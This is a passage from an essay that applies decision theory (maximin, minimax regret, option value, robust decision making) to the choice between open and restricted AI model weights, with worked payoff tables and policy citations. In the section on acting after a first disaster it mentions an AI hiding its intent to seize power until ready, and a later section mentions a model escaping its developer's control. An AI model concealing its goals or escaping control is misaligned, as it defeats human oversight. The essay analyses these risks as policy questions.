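If we ignore the abuse of power and score each mistake by the gaps in the original table, releasing a dangerous model loses 40 points, and so does withholding a harmless one. Releasing the unresolved models then loses 240 points, and withholding them loses 1,600. If Open scores −310 in M, each dangerous release loses 360 points, so releasing the unresolved models loses 2,160. The better default depends on the harm from a dangerous model and on the mix of models in the unresolved group, which no regulator would know. Better tests would make the group smaller and the choice of default less important.

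To set a safe level of exposure for people, toxicologists usually take the level found acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100. The factor is a default safety margin that they can replace when they learn more, not a claim that humans are 100 times as sensitive. An AI regulator could similarly assume by default that attackers will get more out of a model than its testers did.

The default also affects how much anyone learns. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri observes that a company has a reason to investigate its product if it has to show that the product is safe, but may prefer not to look if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. She suggests sharing the burden, so that people who want to regulate would have to offer some evidence of serious harm and the company would have to supply information to win approval.

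However, reversing the burden of proof does not necessarily favour restriction. If the burden falls on anyone who creates a threat, it also falls on the people who would control a restricted technology. They would have to show that neither they nor their successors will abuse the technology, which no laboratory test can show. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people facing difficult problems, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". A strict burden on both sides would rule out both Open and Restricted.

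### Open by default

The August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers explicitly rejects precaution. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if the evidence reaches a minimum level of confidence and the model poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce by less costly means. The essay also argues that Americans would not accept limits on speech, groceries or electricity based on unproven risks, and that AI is becoming just as essential.

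Its evidence comes from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found wide disagreement about loss of control over AI. The report also found it unclear whether AI would help cyber attackers more than defenders, or how much it would help people spread pandemic pathogens. Bengio treats the same kind of disagreement as a reason for caution. The two arguments differ mainly over what to do when evidence is lacking.

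The essay also said that the best models in 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The restricted release of Mythos suggests that this is no longer true for hacking.

In practice the essay is closer to the safety camp than its language suggests. If necessary, it would accept a legal duty on developers of the most advanced models to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision. *Beyond the Binary* also starts with an assessment before release. The remaining disagreement is over models like the 46 in the example, which the essay would let developers release and *Beyond the Binary* would hold back.

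In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, gave a fuller account of their objections for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention. It acts on harms that people anticipate but have not seen. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose models criminals might misuse. And it avoids the normal democratic process, for example by relying on emergency powers. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

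This is a sliding scale, so it doesn't rule out precaution. They place voluntary government testing before release fairly low on it and consider export controls on chips modest. A licensing system that gives officials continuing authority over which models anyone may publish would be near the top. They expect such a system to keep expanding, because rivals can match the leading models within months and the government would need ever stricter controls to hold them back. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance by screening synthetic DNA orders and testing the computer systems of hospitals and schools.

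Opponents of precautionary restrictions cite the history of encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself guaranteed access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

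Steel's survey of environmental and health regulation suggests the opposite lesson. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, long delays in responding to new dangers have repeatedly led to serious harm, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved little or no regulation. In one, the government only required a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Steel attributes the pattern to politics, because influential companies benefit now, while the harm is uncertain or distant. Leading AI companies fit that description whether they publish their models or keep them closed. The encryption controls, however, were real restrictions on software, so they are a closer precedent for restricting open weights than the saccharin label is.

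### A threat on each side

The AI Frontiers essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work with tools rented from a few large companies. This threat is also unproved, and the essay supports it by analogy with search engines, cloud services and social media, which people already depend on but cannot inspect or control. The essay also concedes that openness might not prevent the problem, because only a few rich companies may be able to afford to build the most advanced models, and they may stop sharing them. The evidence for the threat and for the remedy is about as uncertain as the evidence the essay considers insufficient to justify a restriction.

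In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, describes a more extreme danger. Responding to the *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper, he argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safety will therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a limited service. People with the full model can do far more with it, including building better models, so their lead will grow. Others will then try to steal the model or get jobs in the companies and agencies that control it. Eventually a few groups could become more powerful than any state, which Howard thinks could destroy society.

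Howard grants that nobody is certain AI will become so powerful, but he urges extreme care before legislating because the effects may be irreversible. In Randall's terms, the threat (T) is catastrophic, the evidence (E) is a plausible mechanism and some history, and the remedy (R) is not to regulate the development of models. Howard would instead regulate dangerous uses and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. His argument has the same structure as Bengio's, though he doesn't call it precaution.

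The white paper said that uncertainty about the best form of regulation should not impede immediate action, which is close to the wording of the Rio Declaration. Howard replied that perhaps uncertainty should impede it. Each side treats uncertainty as a reason to act against the danger it fears and to wait before acting against the other danger. Howard also argued that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. Progress since then has made that forecast hard to defend. But faster progress also strengthens his argument about power, because a more capable model gives its owners a bigger advantage.

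### Whether coercion needs more justification

Open-access advocates can reply that the two cases are not alike. A restriction forces people to do without something, while a policy of openness mostly requires the government to leave them alone. In their earlier essay on extinction probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor based this argument on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks the chance of mass misuse is tiny can reasonably reject a ban justified by a high estimate.

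This answers part of the objection. Howard and the AI Frontiers essay can rely on weaker evidence when they argue only that the government should hold back. They lose that advantage if they argue for more, such as an order that every developer publish its weights. Such an order would also be coercive, and its supporters would have to justify it to developers who reasonably believe that publication is dangerous.

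The principle is also less helpful against private restriction. The AI Frontiers essay begins with OpenAI and Meta voluntarily keeping their best models closed. Because companies are free not to publish, an argument against state coercion supports keeping open weights legal but gives no reason to object when every leading laboratory keeps its models closed, which Zuckerberg considers the most dangerous course.

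Safety advocates can also appeal to liberty. Under the harm principle, a government may restrict freedom to prevent harm to other people. The harm must normally be severe and probable, but some philosophers extend the principle to uncertain harms that are severe enough and scientifically plausible. The victims of an engineered pandemic would not have agreed to the risk, and they could reasonably reject a developer's belief that it was acceptable. If a policy must be justified to everyone who reasonably disagrees, a model's release would have to be justified to these victims, just as a restriction would have to be justified to developers.

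One argument from Steel, a defender of precaution, still favours open access. People commonly think it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, and some philosophers have used this to argue for precautionary regulation. Steel rejects that argument because a regulation is itself a government action. Officials who ban open weights have helped to cause harm if the ban helps someone seize power, whereas officials who allow open weights have failed to prevent harm if a terrorist uses a model. A strict distinction between causing and allowing harm would thus make officials more reluctant to restrict access.

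How much this matters depends on the size of the extra burden. If the chooser subtracts a fixed penalty from Restricted in every state because it is coercive, any penalty above 10 switches maximin from Restricted to Open under the original payoffs. If Open scores −310 in M, the penalty has to exceed 330, which is more than three times the best score in the table. A special concern for liberty can decide a close case, but it can't outweigh a pandemic unless people value freedom from regulation far more than most appear to.

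### When precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". If every risky activity must be regulated even when nobody can show that harm is likely, then regulation must itself be regulated, because it also creates risks. The principle therefore forbids action, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they focus on one danger and neglect how likely the others are.

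The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that shows the problem in the example. It removes every option that has any chance of an outcome below a fixed level. If the level is 15, the rule removes Open, which scores 10 in M, and keeps Restricted, whose worst score is 20. It removes both options if the level is 25 and neither if the level is 5. Only a level between 10 and 20 produces a decision, and the parties would have to know the payoffs to choose it.

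Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Randall argues that most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply works well for many environmental hazards, such as asbestos, where nobody feared that limits would cause a catastrophe. It is weaker for AI access, where serious people fear both that wide access could allow catastrophic misuse and that restrictions could help someone seize power.

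Steel finds several other replies inadequate. One is to ignore threats that fall below some minimum standard of evidence, but that doesn't help when the precaution's own harms also meet the standard. Another is to judge a precaution only against the danger it addresses, as when a surgeon gives a patient antibiotics to prevent infection without considering the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore such effects. Tokson's argument for AI regulation has the same weakness, since it leaves out the possibility that regulation could concentrate power.

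Steel's own solution is to require proportionality, which he divides into two tests. The consistency test requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. The efficiency test requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass. He suggests deciding first which harms to prevent, and then choosing the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent answer. Some policies will fail the consistency test under every version of the principle. If a pre-emptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is one of them, precaution can't justify it.

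A rule against any access policy that could plausibly lead to mass death or lasting tyranny fails the consistency test because it rules out both Open and Restricted. A higher standard of evidence might fix this, but the result depends on the kind of evidence required. If the rule requires a controlled test, it can rule out releasing a model that helps novices plan an attack, but it can't rule out restriction, because nobody can run such a test on future rulers. If the rule instead requires repeated historical precedents, it rules out concentrated power and permits open release. Steel's procedure is to use the least demanding standard, but it is hard to say which of these two is less demanding.

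The procedure is more useful for comparing broad policies with narrow ones. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez complain that the AI community is splitting between supporters of two bad outcomes, power concentrated in a few laboratories and powerful open models without adequate oversight. A rule against any outcome below, say, 50 would exclude both Open and Restricted. It would allow Targeted, which involves testing models and withholding only the dangerous ones, as long as the tests work.

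Farber avoids paralysis by using α-maxmin, which weighs an option's best prospect as well as its worst. He presents it as a form of precaution that also guards against losing the best case. He thinks it supports strong measures against climate change and milder ones for nanotechnology. AI has something in common with both. It offers very large benefits and possibly catastrophic harms, so the weight given to the worst case matters a great deal.

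### Dangers that nobody has listed

Every threat discussed so far is one that somebody can describe. Some people support precaution because they fear surprises, which have no place in an ordinary payoff table. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) suggests a way to include them.

Standard decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, where 0 means impossible. These numbers are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1, so a chooser can raise one without lowering the others. To apply minimax regret, the chooser multiplies the regret in each state by the state's membership. Someone who doubts that controllers would abuse their power can give C a lower membership instead of excluding it. If N and M have full membership, Open wins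 if C's membership is above about 0.57, and below that the two options tie.

Dominitz and Manski add an unlisted state that stands for everything nobody has thought of. The chooser doesn't know the payoffs in that state but may be able to put bounds on how far one option could fall short of the other. Precaution makes sense when one option has well-understood results and the other could have unforeseen bad ones. They illustrate this with climate policy, where gradual cuts in emissions may turn out worse than any current model predicts. They do not apply it to AI access.

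In the AI example, a safety advocate would say that Open is the option with the surprises, because nobody can foresee what millions of people will do with a model that they can modify freely. Suppose the three listed states have full membership and the unlisted one has a membership of 0.5. The largest regrets in the listed states are still 40 for Open and 70 for Restricted. The results then depend on the limits:

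| How far an option could fall short in the unlisted state | Open's largest regret | Restricted's largest regret | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open by up to 100, Restricted not at all | 50 | 70 | Open |
| Open by up to 200, Restricted not at all | 100 | 70 | Restricted |
| Either by up to 200 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| Open by up to 200, Restricted by up to 300 | 100 | 150 | Open |

Dominitz and Manski also consider weighting each option's payoffs by membership and summing them. Open leads by 70 points in the listed states, but in the table's second row the unlisted state could favour Restricted by anything from 0 to 100 points after weighting. This method therefore gives no definite ranking in that row, whereas minimax regret chooses Restricted.

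Fear of the unknown therefore supports restriction only if Open's unknown risks are worse than those of restriction. Howard would say that restriction's are worse, since he expects the effects of AI regulation to be complex and hard to predict, and outsiders can't examine a closed model to find out what its owners could do with it. A safety advocate can answer that a company can correct a closed model after a surprise but can't recall an open one.

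## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

Nobody can recall a published model, which matters even to a chooser who trusts probabilities and maximises expected value. A developer who keeps a model closed for a year may know more by then and can still publish it, but publishing today removes that later choice. Option value is what a chooser gains by keeping a choice open until they know more.

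Economists set out the idea in two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that undeveloped land has extra value if people may later learn what it is worth and cannot restore it after building on it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Even a risk-neutral planner will choose the irreversible step too often if they replace the uncertain benefits of the forest with their average.

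OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the mechanism using a government's choice between preserving a forest and converting it to farmland. The government knows what the farms would earn but not what the forest is worth. In the chapter's invented figures, waiting and then preserving the forest brings 320 if the forest is valuable and 60 if it isn't, while waiting and then converting it brings 140 either way. A government that waits to learn the forest's value can therefore get 320 if the forest is valuable and 140 if it isn't. If the government commits to preservation at the start, it gets only 60 from a forest that isn't valuable. But waiting gains nothing if no new information will arrive.

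Waiting also has disadvantages. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gave the rule that businesses should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. People seem to reason roughly this way. An experiment by Rauchs and Willinger (1996), reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prediction holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in exchange for more at another.

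### The example in two periods

Let the probabilities be 0.6 for N, in which neither danger is real, 0.3 for M, in which misuse is real, and 0.1 for C, in which controllers abuse their power. Releasing the models now is worth 72 and restricting them permanently is worth 53. Now suppose developers can restrict the models, learn which state is true, and then choose. They would release in N for 100, restrict in M for 50 and release in C for 90:

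0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 = 84

The option value is 84 − 72 = 12, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 12 points. All of this gain comes from avoiding a 40-point mistake in M, which has a probability of 0.3. Developers only need to find out whether misuse is real, because Open is the better option in both N and C.

One drawback of waiting is that people lose benefits while the models stay closed. If the payoffs cover ten years and are spread evenly, and people receive Restricted's payoffs until the wait ends, each year of waiting loses 3.1 points. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lasts less than about 3.9 years.

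The figure of 12 also assumes perfect information. A less reliable test might raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time when M is true and 20 per cent when M is false. If developers restrict after an alarm and release otherwise, waiting has an expected value of 75.4, and the option value falls to 3.4. If the rates are 60 and 40 per cent, the test is worthless, because Open has the higher expected value even after an alarm.

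The calculation has a larger gap. It assumes that developers can still release the models in C at the end of the wait, but the controllers might have used that time to make themselves impossible to remove. Waiting would then bring 20 in C instead of 90:

| Probabilities of N, M and C | Open now | Wait, if people can still remove abusers | Wait, if abusers have entrenched themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
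| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 72 | 84 | 77 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 70 | 82 | 61 |

With entrenchment and the original probabilities, waiting is better only if the loss from the delay is less than 5 points. When the probability of C rises to 0.3, waiting is worse by 9 points even if the delay itself causes no loss.

If m is the probability of misuse (M) and c is the probability of abuse of power (C), the gain from a free wait is 40m if people can still remove abusers and 40m − 70c if they can't. In the second, entrenched case, waiting is worthwhile only if misuse is at least 1.75 times as likely as abuse of power. The 40 and the 70 are the largest regrets of Open and Restricted, now weighted by probability. An entrenched wait has the same worst payoff (20) and largest regret (70) as permanent restriction, so a chooser without probabilities gets the same answers as before. Maximin favours waiting, and minimax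 regret favours immediate release.

Option value can also favour openness. If Open scores −310 in M, then at the original probabilities releasing now is worth −24 and permanent restriction is worth 53. A government that had to make a final choice between them would restrict permanently. Waiting is worth more than either, at 84, or 77 with entrenchment, because developers can still release the models if misuse turns out not to be a danger. Someone who is very worried about misuse therefore has a reason to oppose permanent restriction.

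That change to a single payoff lowers the value of immediate release by 96 points, eight times the original option value. The OECD chapter describes a similar result from Costa Rica, where uncertainty about the value of tropical forests justified preserving more of them. But that uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

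### Published weights and slow defences

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei gives the main reason to expect a large loss from releasing model weights too early: a biological agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. Unless they are extremely fast, the disease will do much of its damage before they can respond. In his statement for Anthropic, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even in the best case. A developer who regretted a release after seeing an outbreak could not withdraw the weights or prevent most of the deaths.

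Amodei also argues that skill has protected people so far. Someone able to make a dangerous virus is usually highly trained and has a career to lose, while a disturbed person who wants to kill at random usually lacks the training and discipline, which AI could supply. He thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over several years in which millions of people have the means. A first year without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that M is false.

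Besides bringing information, a delay gives governments time to build early-warning systems, improve air disinfection and speed up vaccine development, all of which would raise Open's payoff in M. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* proposes that open models should trail the best closed ones by a year or two, so that the world can evaluate large risks and prepare for them. If open models catch up, it calls for a "responsible disclosure" period, in which people could use a model in their defences before its weights are released.

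Delay keeps the choice open only if every developer delays. If one publishes a model with the same dangerous abilities, those who wait give up the benefits of release without keeping those abilities from attackers. Amodei accepts that safety testing would be effective only if it were global and included China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because the Chinese government doesn't want such attacks either.

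Zuckerberg, in his essay for Meta, proposes getting the information that waiting would provide without delaying releases. Developers would provide the government with engineers and intermediate versions of a model during training, so that it could secure critical systems before the model came out. He considers even a two-month lead incredibly valuable and thinks that delaying American releases by a month could end the country's lead. His plan would avoid almost all of the disadvantage of waiting. It could work for software, which engineers can repair in weeks, but a few months' notice of a model's biological abilities would not be enough to build defences that take years.

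### Power that nobody can take back

Restriction may be just as hard to undo. According to the OECD chapter, climate policy poses the same problem, because people can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions or the climate they lose by waiting. When both options are irreversible, the chooser can't decide by avoiding irreversible steps and has to compare the two losses.

Amodei makes part of the open-access argument himself when he warns that a government with powerful AI could be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow, because it would not need people to carry out its orders. He is writing mainly about authoritarian states, but open-access advocates apply the point to anyone who controls a restricted technology, including companies and democratic governments.

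Entrenchment could also happen gradually and without a dictator. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls on AI to keep growing and compare them with the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Those rules could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium and did not need rebuilding every few years. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and other digital technologies with dangerous uses will follow it, so the extra powers the government gains from these controls could become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of controls to say in advance whether they would accept limits on open weights, government approval for every new model, or restrictions on where researchers may travel.

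The essay's historical cases are mixed. Terrorists' use of dynamite contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance, which Americans came to accept. But courts and later administrations undid the controls on encryption. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a senator proposed making it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but the law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. These cases suggest that entrenchment is possible but not certain. With the table's second set of probabilities, a free wait is worthwhile if the chance that abusers entrench themselves in C is below about 57 per cent.

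Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if society relied on restriction instead of preparation, a breakthrough that made training cheaper could suddenly put dangerous models in many hands and do more damage than an earlier, gradual spread would have.

Releasing a model can also provide information. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the usual case for delay may disappear when a decision-maker can learn only by making the irreversible commitment, using the release of genetically modified organisms as its example. Open weights partly fit this description, because releasing them shows how many people try to misuse the model and, as *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* points out, makes the public more aware of what AI can do.

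### Acting after the first small disaster

The best-developed case for learning this way is *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. Alexander predicts that open weights probably can't last, but he declines to campaign against them. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters and tend to overreact after one happens, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so advocates who demand early action use up goodwill and usually fail. He thinks they should demand early action only if waiting for the first "foreshock", a small disaster that precedes a large one, would be too late.

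Alexander applies this test to three dangers:

- **AI takeover** gives no warning. An AI that intended to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, and researchers might need years to prepare a defence. Early action is therefore worth the political cost.
- **Hacking** gives plenty of warning. Criminals already attack people every day, and AI would make the damage grow visibly. After some billions of dollars in losses, the public would panic and the government would ban open weights, long before the internet collapsed.
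- **Biological terrorism** probably gives warning. The median death toll among attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero, and agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Alexander expects an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people instead of one to bring an immediate crackdown.

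The possible benefits of openness are another reason to wait. Alexander thinks that open weights could let people enter an age of powerful AI as independent owners instead of dependants of a few companies, and that supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

In the table, a timely reaction makes Open less disastrous in M. Suppose it raises Open's payoff there from 10 to 40, which is still below the 50 from restriction because the first disaster does some harm and the published copies remain in use. At the original probabilities, releasing now is then worth 81 instead of 72, and the gain from waiting shrinks from 12 to 3. If the controllers could entrench themselves during a wait, waiting would be worth 4 less than releasing now.

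A late ban can work only on models that developers haven't yet published. It would stop the model that makes attackers a thousand times as effective, but not the earlier one that doubled their effectiveness. Alexander's argument therefore requires that attackers' effectiveness increase in small steps from one model to the next, and that an attack happen during one of the early steps.

Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short time between models that are slightly helpful to attackers and models that are extremely helpful. But he expects better tools to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks the hacking alone would alarm the public.

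Some evidence supports the worry. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He wrote in January 2026 that attackers had used language models, but not for biology. The doubling that Alexander expects to produce a warning may therefore have already happened without producing one, although Anthropic had added safeguards to its own models. A warning about hacking would help only if governments responded by restricting AI's biological abilities too.

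Governments may also be slow to react. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander makes a similar point about slowing AI development in general. He argues that countries and companies need so long to coordinate a slowdown that it will be too late if they start only when they need one. A ban on new open weights would be simpler for one country to impose, but stopping foreign developers from publishing would still require other countries' cooperation.

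If a timely reaction is uncertain and has probability r, the gain from a free wait becomes 12 − 9r, or 5 − 9r with entrenchment. In the entrenched case, release is better if r is above about 56 per cent. If Open scores −310 in M without a reaction and 40 with one, that threshold rises to about 96 per cent. Alexander's approach is therefore easiest to accept for hacking, where a failure to react in time would be expensive but would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

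### Zuckerberg's plan to adjust

Zuckerberg also proposes to act after harm appears, but he is more optimistic than Alexander, who would be shocked if defenders avoided even a small disaster. Zuckerberg expects defenders to have the advantage, and his essay for Meta reports that companies dealing with recent security incidents used open models to repair vulnerabilities. He promises to adjust if harmful examples emerge, but only for biological and chemical weapons.

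He doesn't say how serious an example would have to be, who would decide, or what the adjustment would involve. A foiled plot, a failed attack and an epidemic could all count as harmful examples, but only a response to the first two would come before mass deaths. Without an agreed signal, a company that profits from release could always say the evidence was insufficient. Meta's new governance rules partly address this because an independent board of directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. An adaptive plan with triggers would go further by setting both the signal and the response in advance.

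Once a model's weights are released, any adjustment that still works would have to operate outside the model. Zuckerberg proposes controls on physical materials, and Narayanan and Kapoor want DNA screening. Both would hinder an attacker who already had the weights. Zuckerberg also asks for faster approval of new treatments. These measures take time to set up, so waiting for a first attack would make them less useful. In an MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no federal law required American suppliers to screen orders.

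## Robust decision-making: policies that hold up across many futures

A promise to change course if harm appears is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand what to watch for and how to respond. Planners of water supplies, flood defences and energy systems often make these decisions with Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American policy research institute. They look for a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is best in none.

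RDM grew out of a dispute about computer models. In the early 1980s, RAND simulated future wars to help the American government decide which weapons to buy. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982 and a British fleet set out on a two-month voyage to retake them, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the result. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. RDM looks for a specific kind of insight, because a model that can't predict a war may still show which plans would fail and under what conditions.

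Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the analysis "backward". Policymakers usually start with a forecast and choose the policy that suits it. If they disagree about the forecast, they argue over that instead of the policy. If they agree, the policy may still fail because the forecast was wrong. An RDM study starts with the policy and proceeds in four steps:

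1. The people with a stake in the decision agree on their aims, the policies to compare, the facts they don't know and what would count as failure. Analysts build a model that connects the policies to their results.
2. The analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. A future is a more detailed version of a state, with a value for every uncertain factor.
3. Statistical software searches the results for the few conditions that best distinguish the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
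4. The participants revise the policy to deal with those conditions, weigh the improvement against its cost, and repeat the process until they settle on something.

Participants don't have to say how likely each future is. They consider probability only at the end, when they can use break-even analysis on the futures in which the policy fails. Failure can mean missing a fixed target or falling too far short of the best policy for that future, a shortfall called regret.

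### A water plan and an insurance law

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California, adopted a 25-year plan for a fast-growing region. The agency intended to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but had not considered climate change. In 2007 RAND began helping it test the plan against 200 futures that differed in climate, costs and how well the agency carried out its projects. The agency counted the plan as failing in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above its best estimate.

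The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Three of the six uncertain factors together explained the failures: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then tested a version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a preset limit. This reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose the adaptive version with more recycling and storage of surplus water for dry years, which had 25 failures. A plan with every available improvement would have eliminated almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted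 climate change supported the chosen plan.

Most of the gain came from the commitment to check and correct, so it depends on the agency acting when the limit is passed. A real agency may not act, although a simulated one always does. Water shortages also develop over years, and an agency can measure them.

A second study is closer to the AI problem because it involved the behaviour of politicians. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government guaranteed insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated renewing the guarantee in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 per cent of the losses, along with 16 other factors, and found that the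 guarantee would save taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. Almost any figure other than zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. Nobody can predict how the controllers of a restricted AI model will behave, but analysts can test policies against a range of behaviour without assuming it is good or bad.

### Signposts and triggers

An adaptive plan has four parts: an action to take now, a signpost to monitor, a trigger value at which the plan changes, and a response prepared in advance. Planners choose the signposts by looking for assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved false.

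Suppose a government permits open weights because it believes that novices can't use current models to make a pathogen. Its signpost could be a regular laboratory trial, and its trigger could be a result in which novices with a model complete twice as many steps as novices with only the internet. The government might then withhold the weights of more capable models and require checks on DNA orders. A government that restricts access because it trusts auditors to supervise the controllers also needs a signpost. If a provider refused an audit, for example, the government might license more competitors or order the release of older models.

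Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have triggers. Each defines levels of dangerous capability and commits to withholding a model that reaches one until it has the required safeguards. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) considers these plans adaptive but too narrow, because each covers one company and treats each type of hazard separately. They have no explicit response to a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or to a model that escapes its developer's control but can't improve itself. One of the few provisions that take account of other companies weakens protection, because it lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reaches the same level without them.

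Mengesha proposes a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. The proposal draws on experiments in which players contribute to preventing a shared disaster. When they don't know where the danger point is, their contributions collapse, even if they would all prefer to cooperate, because they stop expecting others to contribute.

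A trigger that is too sensitive can cause false alarms, which damage the plan's credibility and lead people to press for looser standards, while one that isn't sensitive enough can let harm build up unnoticed. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, adds that where everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a signpost may be visible only when it is already time to act. That problem is worse for the abuse of power than for hacking, because companies report many of the attacks they suffer, while people who plan to entrench themselves in power have strong reasons to hide it.

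### A third option in the table

An option called Staged combines testing and delay. Developers test a powerful model, give it to a limited group first, and release the weights later if the tests and early use reveal no serious danger. Staged resembles the earlier Targeted option, but it assumes less reliable tests and delays every powerful model.

| Option | N | M | C | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
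| Open | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Restricted | 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged | 85 | 35 | 55 | 35 |

In state N, where neither danger is real, people lose some benefits during the delay. In M, where misuse is real, testing stops some dangerous releases and defenders gain time, but some attackers still get what they need. In C, where controllers abuse their power, their lead is temporary instead of permanent.

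Staged isn't the best option in any state. The case for it depends on a minimum that an option must reach in every state, as in Peterson's rule. If the minimum is 15, both Staged and Restricted pass. If it is 30, only Staged passes. If it is 40, no option passes, and the participants have to find a better policy or accept a lower minimum.

Requiring a policy to meet a threshold in every state works like maximin, except that the worst outcome only has to meet the threshold. RDM analysts more often count the share of futures in which a policy meets it, so one extreme future doesn't decide the result. Either way, people who are confident about the probabilities can lose expected value by choosing the robust option. If the probability of M is 0.2 and that of C is 0.1, Staged has an expected value of 72 and Open has 81. If the probability of C stays at 0.1, Staged has the highest expected value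 only when the probability of M is between 0.425 and 0.65.

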